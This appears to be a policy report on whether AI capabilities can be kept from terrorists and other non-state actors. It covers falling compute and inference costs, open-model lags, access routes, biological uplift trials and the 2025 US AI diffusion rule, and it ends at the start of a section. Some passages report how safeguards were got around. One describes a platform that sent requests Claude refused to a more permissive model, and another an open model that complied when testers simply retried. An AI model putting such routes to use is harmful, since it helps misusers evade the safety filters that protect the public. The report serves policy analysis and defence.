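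This argument does not count against every control on chips. Toner calls semiconductor export controls useless for stopping someone with eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. She also favours delaying the spread of dangerous abilities to give society time to adapt. The value of the delay depends on how fast the computing requirement falls.

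### How fast the requirement falls

Suppose that a dangerous skill first appears in a model that took 25,000 chips a few months to train. If the compute needed to train an equally skilled model falls by two-thirds each year, training one in the same amount of time would take about 8,300 chips after one year, 930 after three and 100 after five.

A threefold yearly fall in the compute required for a fixed performance is close to one widely used estimate. A 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that this compute had halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of two- to sixfold.

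More recent estimates are higher. Anson Ho, who worked on some of the earlier ones, reviewed the evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between two and fifty. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which compares the cheapest models to reach successive levels of ability. Its headline number is a weighted average, and Ho lists the median from the same analysis as sixteenfold. With Ho's range in place of the single assumed rate, the example looks like this:

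| Yearly fall in compute | Chips after two years | Chips after five years | Time until 100 chips suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6,250 | 780 | 8 years |
| Threefold | 2,800 | 100 | 5 years |
| Tenfold | 250 | Fewer than 1 | 2 years 5 months |
| Fiftyfold | 10 | Fewer than 1 | 1 year 5 months |

The table shows how soon a chip inventory would stop being effective, though "fewer than 1" should not be taken literally, because no trend of this kind can continue forever. Suppose that inspectors can reliably notice 1,000 missing chips but not 100. A group could train the dangerous model on 1,000 chips after about three years if the number needed falls threefold a year, or after about seventeen months if it falls tenfold a year. Chips are also improving. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023.

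Ho gives several reasons to distrust the exact rates. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so researchers often have to estimate trends from a handful of models. These trends may also overstate progress when developers tune their models to the tests. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. In one set of experiments, replacing an older design with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in small training runs and by a factor of 26 in runs thirty times larger. A group with 100 chips would gain less from such advances than a company with 100,000, so the compute it needs would fall more slowly than the average suggests.

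Another complication is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities for 3 per cent of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute that another developer had already used to train the large model. Part of the measured fall in training compute may therefore depend on leading developers continuing to train large models and give others access. Chip controls can't stop a small developer from benefiting in this way, although a leading developer can make distillation harder by limiting how customers use its models.

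Barnett thinks governments would probably also have to restrict research into more efficient AI if they wanted to hold a capability back for more than a few months. US secrecy laws on nuclear weapon design offer a precedent. But a company that finds a way to train models more cheaply can profit from it immediately, which was never true of improved bomb designs. Restricting this research would mean policing a large commercial industry, though Barnett notes that relatively few people can advance the state of the art.

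### The falling price of using a model

Small groups are more likely to use an existing model than to train one, so the price of running models matters more for them than the price of training them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how the cost of reaching a given test score fell between April 2024 and late 2025, multiplying the tokens each model used on the test by the lowest available price per token. Among the cheapest models at each level of performance, the cost fell five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, an attack that required $10,000 worth of model use would cost $1,000 to $2,000 a year later and $100 to $400 after two years.

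Competition and cheaper hardware explain part of this. To isolate the effect of better software, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which many firms can offer at close to cost, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year, close to the 2024 estimate for training, although the two studies used different data.

The rate of decline varied widely around that average. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. This is bad for nonproliferation because the abilities governments want to keep scarce are mostly new and advanced. The evidence is weaker for programming, where the researchers had only 21 price observations and could not rule out that prices had not fallen at all.

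List prices have also fallen, although the figures mix models of very different quality. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median price of a million tokens at about $30 in early 2023 and under $0.50 three years later. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that the budget models of 2026 match the flagship models of just one quarter earlier on most tests of professional work and multi-step tasks.

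### How far open models trail closed ones

Prices matter less to a government if the companies that sell access can refuse dangerous customers. They can't do that with an open-weight model, so they control access to a given ability only until an open model matches it. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an October 2025 measurement had put the gap at about three months.

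Other methods give longer lags than Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American leaders. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can train for questions they have seen, so the longer figure is probably closer to the true lag on unfamiliar work.

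The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests, which ranged from simple exercises to a simulated attack on a company network. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten in 2025. Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28. V4-Pro's safeguards barely hindered the testers, since it refused a few tasks but complied when they tried again.

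A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The best open model of the previous month had reached step 11. The agencies judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once someone had given it access to their network.

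Chip shortages have not delayed Chinese AI developers by long so far. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet in AISI's tests of individual hacking skills, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as an Anthropic model released four months earlier. Zhipu is a large company with many skilled engineers, and a small embargoed state could not expect to do as well, but it could use the weights Zhipu publishes. By comparison, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, and China became the fifth nuclear power nineteen years after the first American test.

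The largest open models still need a lot of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even at half a byte per weight, the file takes up 1.4 terabytes, about as much as the memory of 44 of the best gaming cards combined. A small group could rent machines of that size. Someone working entirely at home needs a smaller model, but small models have not been far behind the best ones either. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of six to twelve months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and the following July a model with 32 billion weights from the Korean company LG scored 74 per cent. Somala and Emberson warn that developers are more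 likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. Toner gave a more cautious estimate of a couple of years between needing a world-class cluster and needing a gaming chip.

### Can newer models defend against older ones?

Some people reply to Toner that the frontier is what matters. If defenders always have better models than attackers, they can find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them, or design a vaccine against a virus made with an older model. A government would then need to preserve the defenders' lead at the frontier, which chip controls can help it do. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but she treats it as one way to use the time before an ability spreads, not as a reason to pursue nonproliferation in general.

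An attacker may need only one software flaw that a defender has not yet fixed on every machine. Researchers at Epoch AI showed in October 2026 how a fix can help the attacker. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users of the browser receive the update. The researchers used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A better model on the defenders' side would not have protected users still waiting for the update. The developers could help by shortening the delay or withholding the code until the update is ready.

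Defenders do not always need the newest model. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, believes defences proven against one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, responds that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

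The delay is longer in medicine. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. A better model might have shortened the design stage by a few days, but trials and manufacturing took up most of those eleven months.

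## How could terrorists and other non-state actors obtain advanced AI?

A terrorist group that wants advanced AI can open an account with an AI company, download an open-weight model, steal unpublished weights, rent or buy chips to run a model privately, or get help from a friendly government. Export controls on chips mainly affect hardware purchases, and a small group needs very little hardware.

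### Commercial services

Almost anyone with an account can use the best publicly available models. A subscription to a leading chatbot costs about $20 a month, and using one takes no more skill than writing a clear question. Programmers can connect their own software to a model and pay by the token. But the company sees every request and can close the account or inform the police.

People who expect an AI company to refuse them, or who live in a country it does not serve, often get access through someone else. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of its Claude models that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Some users had bought access from unauthorised resellers. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole the digital keys that other firms' software uses to log in to AI services, and used one for about three weeks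 to attack more organisations. Requests made with a stolen key look to the AI company like the victim's own.

Closing accounts does not always keep people out. In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The company traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later set up the platform to use a more permissive competitor for requests that Claude would refuse. The scientists may have had legitimate aims, and Anthropic does not accuse them of intending harm. But a terrorist could use the same kind of platform, and one company's refusals achieve little if a rival sells a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

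The filters did limit what some users got. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks, but only on two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on stronger models blocked the topic. The company judged the weaker models' help to be mostly clerical. But Anthropic has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, and it can only describe the misuse it noticed.

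AI companies and their resellers are best placed to block this route, and governments could require them to check who their customers are. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, warn that restricting access to a capability usually hinders legitimate users too. They prefer to limit or punish harmful uses where that is enough, and to restrict access where the possible harm is very large. A company that monitors its service can restrict suspicious accounts without affecting other users, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do.

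### Open-weight models

Open models are free to download. Someone with a gaming computer can get a small one running in an evening with free software, while the largest require a server and some experience running one. Many firms also host open models for paying customers, often for a few cents per task. These firms can check their customers and refuse requests, so only a group that runs the model itself avoids all supervision. That group has to use a somewhat weaker model, since open models trail the best closed ones by several months.

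The developer's last chance to act is before release. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI published Beam, a model with 501 billion weights, after training it to refuse dangerous requests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that, in the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and answered 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. About one harmful request in nine therefore got through, even though nobody had altered the model to remove its refusals.

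Reflection AI assessed the danger of Beam by comparing it with existing open models, and concluded that it added no material risk. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but if every developer does the same, each new model raises the baseline for the next. Open models can then become much more capable in small steps without any release failing the test.

Open models already score high on a test of laboratory knowledge in molecular biology. Beam and the twelve other open models in the comparison all scored above 43 per cent, while the median expert scored below 33 per cent on questions matched to their own speciality. The test covers knowledge of experiments but does not measure whether a model can help a person complete one.

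Terrorist use of downloaded models is hard to document because the developer never sees it. Investigators would normally learn of it only from a seized computer or a confession, so the small number of public cases is weak evidence of how common it is.

### Theft and leaks

Unpublished weights are much harder to get. RAND's five security levels show what scale of attack a developer at each level should be able to withstand:

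| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' routine operations | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

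A rich terrorist organisation could afford a third-level attack. Islamic State took in hundreds of millions of dollars a year at its height in the mid-2010s. But its hackers mostly defaced websites and published lists of names, and even with that much money, such a group could not quickly recruit ten experts willing to work for it. An insider could do the same damage with far less technical skill.

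In the best-known leaks, the model weights had already left the developer's servers, so no hacker had to break in. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them on an internet forum. A year later, an employee at one of Mistral's customers leaked a model made by the French company.

No terrorist group is publicly known to have stolen a leading model, and a group would have little reason to try if a free model were only a few months behind. Theft by someone else is the greater danger, because a criminal or disgruntled employee who published the weights would make them available to every group at once. The developer is the main party able to prevent this, by limiting how many people and machines can access the weights.

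Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, without access to its weights. In the cases it reported, Anthropic found only one misuse of its most powerful class of models, a case of illicit distillation. If the copier then publishes the resulting model, people whom the original developer would have turned away can use some of the original model's abilities.

### Renting or buying chips

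Whoever has downloaded or stolen a large model still needs a machine to run it. The machine's memory usually sets the minimum size, because all the weights have to fit into it. Developers can shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, at a small cost in quality. For a model with a trillion weights, or parameters, stored at 4 bits each:

- The weights take up 1 trillion × 4 bits, which is 4 trillion bits or 500 gigabytes.
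- A standard server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in all.
- That leaves 140 gigabytes for the text the model is working on.

At the same precision, Beam's weights would need about 250 gigabytes, which fits on four chips. Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, would need three servers. Speed is a smaller obstacle than memory. Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its weights for each token, so a token takes about 47 billion operations, or roughly a ten-thousandth of a second of arithmetic on one H100.

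In 2025, cloud companies commonly rented out H100 chips for $2 to $4 an hour each. Renting an eight-chip server therefore cost $16 to $32 an hour, or about $12,000 to $23,000 a month, while buying one cost around $300,000. Someone who has administered servers could set up the model by following public instructions.

The diffusion rule of January 2025 would have let many foreign buyers each import about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. That is enough for 212 eight-chip servers, each able to run a trillion-parameter model. To require a licence for a single server, the US government would have had to cut the allowance to seven chips, and its officials would then have had to process applications from universities, hospitals and small companies. Even then, the rule would not have applied to buyers inside the United States, who need no export licence.

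Chip controls do much more to limit training than to limit running a trained model. With 1,700 H100s, a buyer could train the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example in about 107 days, but with eight it would take more than 60 years. The controls also limit how many copies of a model a group can run at once, but they cannot stop a small group from running one copy of a model that somebody else has trained.

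Cloud companies could identify customers before renting them servers, as Anderljung and Hazell suggest. This would discourage people who fear leaving a record and help investigators after an attack. But a customer with a false identity or a front company might pass the check, and renting eight chips for an evening looks like ordinary business. The documented cases of large-scale chip smuggling involve buyers in China, not terrorist groups.

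AI can also help people get around export controls. Anthropic reports that a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find middlemen in China and Hong Kong, draft enquiries that hid the final customer and work out prices. The goods were sensors, solar cells and similar items rather than AI chips. Each request looked like routine office work, which made the scheme hard for Anthropic to spot.

### Help from a state

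A government could give a non-state group model weights, an account for a model on the government's servers, a finished AI tool, or engineers to operate one. The group would need little money or skill, but it would depend on its sponsor. Governments have armed such groups before. Libya shipped explosives to the Irish Republican Army in the 1980s, and Iran has supplied Hezbollah with rockets for decades.

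No comparable case involving advanced AI is publicly known. The documented operations were for governments' own benefit. For example, an Iran-linked user had Claude analyse public data and recommend US naval targets, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic closed the account.

A sponsor also has reasons to hold back, since investigators might trace an attack to it and the group might pass the tool on or turn it against the sponsor. Pan and Cheng want governments to affirm that their duties under Resolution 1540 cover the risk that AI will help non-state actors build weapons of mass destruction. But because anyone can download a capable model, a sponsor might help a group more by providing a laboratory or trained staff than by supplying AI.

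### What terrorists have done with AI

Terrorists have so far used AI mostly for propaganda and fairly ordinary preparation. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes terrorists' use of language models as scattered and experimental. Islamic State's media arm published a guide to using generative AI securely in 2023. After gunmen attacked a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, supporters of the group's Khorasan branch circulated a video in which an AI-generated newsreader announced its claim of responsibility.

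Lone attackers have also used chatbots, which require no special hardware or stolen weights. The Tsinghua essays describe Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 after weeks of conversation with a chatbot companion that encouraged him. On 1 January 2025 a soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police said he had used ChatGPT in his preparations. OpenAI said the chatbot's answers contained only information already public on the internet. US investigators said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had also consulted an AI chat program.

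Lu and colleagues report broad agreement among the UN, European security researchers and counter-terrorism authorities that terrorist organisations lack the skills and resources to master complex AI systems soon. These bodies do expect AI to amplify what the groups already do. Lu and colleagues also summarise the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which notes that in 2025 several AI companies could not rule out that their new models would significantly help novices develop biological weapons, and that evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks is growing. But the report mostly describes ways in which non-state actors could misuse AI, and gives few cases where they have.

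The evidence on crime is much stronger. Anthropic lists criminals, suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals among those behind its cases, but names no terrorist organisation. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data from about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. A terrorist group with similar tools could try to disrupt a hospital or a water company instead of demanding a ransom, although none is known to have done this with AI.

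### Biological uplift in controlled studies

Uplift is the ability to do harm that a person gains from AI beyond what other available tools provide. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

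Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus not known to cause disease. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did better at growing human cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

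So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic about the novices. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists, who had predicted completion rates of 12 and 27 per cent.

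Other features of the trial could make it overstate or understate how much AI would help terrorists. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain, and the participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But the participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home, and the models are now more than a year old. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect, and recommends running new ones every six months.

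The age of the models may matter a great deal. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. On one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) succeeded, which suggested that poor laboratory work was to blame. But only 29 people had tried a combination of materials and method that could work, and 12 of 29 is 41 per cent. Many of the others had made planning mistakes, often after the AI gave them wrong advice. The researchers found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these errors. They could not tell how many of the misdirected participants would have succeeded with better advice, so 41 per cent is an upper estimate of the success rate for the laboratory work itself.

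AI helps novices much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. AI made no significant difference on one test, which required long written answers about virology.

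*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a trial of 527 teams covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Overall, uplift stayed below the paper's threshold for concern. It was slightly above the threshold for radiological threats, and biological threats were the least concerning. The biological result contrasts with the large effect on biology tests, which suggests that results depend heavily on what researchers ask people to do.

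### Materials, skill and organisation

Sceptics say that information was never the main obstacle. In early 2024 the newsletter Hyperdimensional argued that making a biological weapon takes specialised equipment, know-how and much experimentation, and that a group with all of these probably would not need AI. It recommended controlling the physical steps by requiring firms that make DNA to screen orders and requiring remote-controlled laboratories to check customers. Many scientists still consider existing safeguards sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026).

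The case of Aum Shinrikyo gives this view some support. The group had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone, and its later sarin attacks required a large production effort. A small cell would also have to go months without suppliers, neighbours or its own members alerting the police, and a chatbot can do little to prevent that.

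The sceptics' argument is weaker where an attack needs only basic skills. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, draw on their team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic techniques. In the 2025 trial, more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. A RAND study discussed in the Tsinghua essays similarly cites a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to make explosives.

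Trained people may also gain more from AI than novices do. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI will make some experts dangerous before it makes beginners dangerous. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that scientists could use AI to bridge gaps between their own field and a neighbouring one. The FBI concluded that a US government scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. A virologist who needs help with only one step is therefore a more worrying user than most of the novices in the trials, but far fewer people have that training.

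Advocates of nonproliferation reply that a single success could be enough, because a contagious virus might spread around the world. Suppose 200 people attempt such an attack over several decades, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 per cent. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to about 24 per cent, and at 2.6 times it would be 41 per cent. If AI instead doubled the number of people who try, without improving their odds, it would be 33 per cent. These inputs are invented, and the real chance per attempt could be far lower. But the calculation shows why a modest average uplift can matter much more for a catastrophic attack than for one that harms a few people.

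This reply supports controls on DNA orders and laboratory equipment at least as much as controls on AI. An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so a government can put checks at the steps where they work best and burden the fewest legitimate users.

### Which routes are easiest now?

For a small group without a sponsor, the routes run from easiest to hardest roughly as follows:

1. **Commercial services.** They offer the strongest public models for the least money and skill. They are the obvious choice for translation, propaganda and other requests that look harmless.
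2. **Open-weight models.** They take slightly more effort and are slightly weaker. For openly dangerous requests they may already be the easier option, because no company can close the account of someone who runs a model at home.
3. **Rented or purchased chips.** A group needs them only for the larger open models or for many copies at once. Renting costs far less than buying but usually leaves a record.
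4. **Help from a state.** This could be the easiest route of all for a group with a willing sponsor, but few groups have one, and no public case involves advanced AI.
5. **Theft of unpublished weights.** It takes an insider or a skilled team of hackers, and the thief still has to find the hardware to run the model.

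## What did the 2025 AI diffusion rule require of each group of countries?

In January 2025 the United States tried for the first time to ration AI chips worldwide and to control the export of model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the scheme in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Federal Register printed on 15 January, five days before President Biden left office. BIS required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country, but exempted most sales to close allies and small sales to most other countries. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but that month BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes.

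### Aims

BIS wanted to keep the most advanced models from "countries of concern" (Country Group D:5 and Macau) while letting approved organisations elsewhere benefit from them. It also wanted American companies to keep their lead, and accepted that they would need to build some large data centres abroad. Finally, it wanted the best models to spread in stages, so that officials could study the risks of each generation before its weights were stored around the world.

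Little of the rule's text concerns terrorism. BIS cites an intelligence assessment that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and a Department of Homeland Security report that raises the same concern about non-state actors. In explaining the rule, BIS mentions a terrorist organisation once, as an example of who might steal a model's weights. The text names Iran, Syria and North Korea once, in a reference to older anti-terrorism controls.

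BIS gives China much more attention. It says it restricted chip sales to China in 2022 because of the country's military modernisation and surveillance, and that Chinese companies had since bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. It also wanted approved data centres to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from D:5 companies, a condition that in practice concerns mainly Chinese suppliers.

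BIS left its chip rules for the embargoed states unchanged, with licence applications for advanced chips already facing a presumption of denial. Any new obstacle for North Korea or Iran would therefore have come from the limits on other countries, where a middleman might otherwise collect chips and resell them.

### The three groups

The closest allies are Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg counts 18 allies and partners, while the law firm Perkins Coie lists 19 places because the official list also includes the United States.

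BIS chose countries whose governments had acted to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. It did not publish its assessment of each country. It chose only ten of the European Union's 27 members.

The most restricted group consisted of the 24 countries then in D:5, the BIS list of countries under US arms embargoes, and Macau, a Chinese territory that BIS names separately. Perkins Coie lists only 22 of the 24, leaving out Burma and Ethiopia.

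All other countries fell into the middle group, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of capped countries at about 120. The rule gives no total, but 120 looks too low. Of the United Nations' 193 members, 18 were on the allied list (Taiwan, also on the list, is not a member) and 24 were under an embargo, which leaves 151.

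| | Closest allies | Middle group | Arms-embargoed states and Macau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 18, plus the United States | About 150 countries | 24 countries and Macau |
| Data-centre chips without a licence | No limit, if the buyer signs a certificate | About 1,700 H100s per owner per year | None |
| Licence applications for chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of approval up to about 50,000 H100s per country, then a policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
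| Weights of the most advanced closed models | No licence needed | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

A company's group also depended on where its ultimate parent had its headquarters. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives the example of Volvo. Sweden was on the allied list, but the Swedish carmaker would have faced the limits on Chinese companies because its majority owner is the Chinese company Geely. Likewise, a Polish company could not have avoided the middle group's limits by opening a data centre in Germany and using the allied exemption.

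### The quotas in numbers of chips

BIS set its quotas in total processing performance (TPP) so that it would not have to rewrite them for each new chip. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the result is nearly the same.

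This puts the H100 well inside the controls. They covered every data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and some densely built ones from 1,600. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, likewise describes the H100 as exceeding the thresholds almost tenfold. Dividing the rule's quotas by 15,824 gives the number of whole H100s that each allowed:

| Provision | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
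| Licence-free allowance, per owner per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,924 |
| Country allocation after a government agreement | Up to 1.58 billion | 99,848 |
| Approved national data-centre company, start of 2025 | 633 million | 40,002 |
| The same company, end of 2025 | 1.5825 billion | 100,006 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,020 |

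The totals match the rounded figures of 1,700, 50,000, 100,000 and 320,000 in Tom's Hardware. The quotas for national data-centre companies are exact multiples of 15,825, which suggests that BIS chose round numbers of H100s and then converted them to TPP. Buyers of newer chips would have got fewer. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so a country's allocation would have covered about 22,000.

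A country's allocation was a three-year total shared by all its ordinary licence applicants. It did not include chips bought before 2025, chips imported under the licence-free allowance, or chips that went to approved data-centre companies. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count either.

Every country in the middle group had the same allocation, whatever its size. Malta could have imported about one H100 for every 11 inhabitants, and India one for every 29,000.

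The small allowance fell well short of what a leading model needs, as BIS intended. At the practical speed assumed earlier, 1,699 H100s would take about four years and eight months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that BIS set for controlling a model's weights. A full country allocation could do so in about 58 days if one company held all of it in one place. The country allocation left room for serious AI development, although building the largest models would have required many more chips.

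Besides the annual allowance, BIS gave every country outside the embargoed group a separate exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as powerful gaming cards.

### Approved data-centre companies

Companies that wanted more chips could apply to become validated end users, which are buyers that BIS has vetted in advance and that don't need a licence for each shipment. BIS created two versions of this status for data centres.

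Companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country could seek universal status, a single approval to build in any country outside the embargoed group. They could place no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power in countries outside the allied list, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of those countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with a million H100s could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group, including up to 70,000 in Poland.

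Companies from the middle group could seek national status, which covered one country at a time. Several companies could hold this status in the same country, each with its own quota. Each quota was scheduled to rise from 40,000 H100s at the start of 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. BIS meant this schedule to keep each company about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models.

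An approved company had to meet the American government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, vet anyone who could enter a data centre unescorted, and build server rooms without windows. It also had to have either guards patrolling day and night or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. It needed permission to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold outside the United States and the allied countries.

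The company would report twice a year how many chips it had bought, moved and installed at each site, and how many it had lost, scrapped or resold. BIS could audit its records and buildings. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they could show that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

These duties come close to the inventory that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed two months later, but BIS applied them to the largest buyers, which would have the most to lose from being caught breaking the rules. A buyer that stayed within the small allowance only had to sign a certificate. The limit applied to the ultimate parent, so a company could not claim a separate allowance for each subsidiary. But a smuggler who set up ten front companies that seemed unrelated could have sought up to 16,990 H100s a year, and BIS would have had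 to discover the link between them.

### A buyer in the middle group

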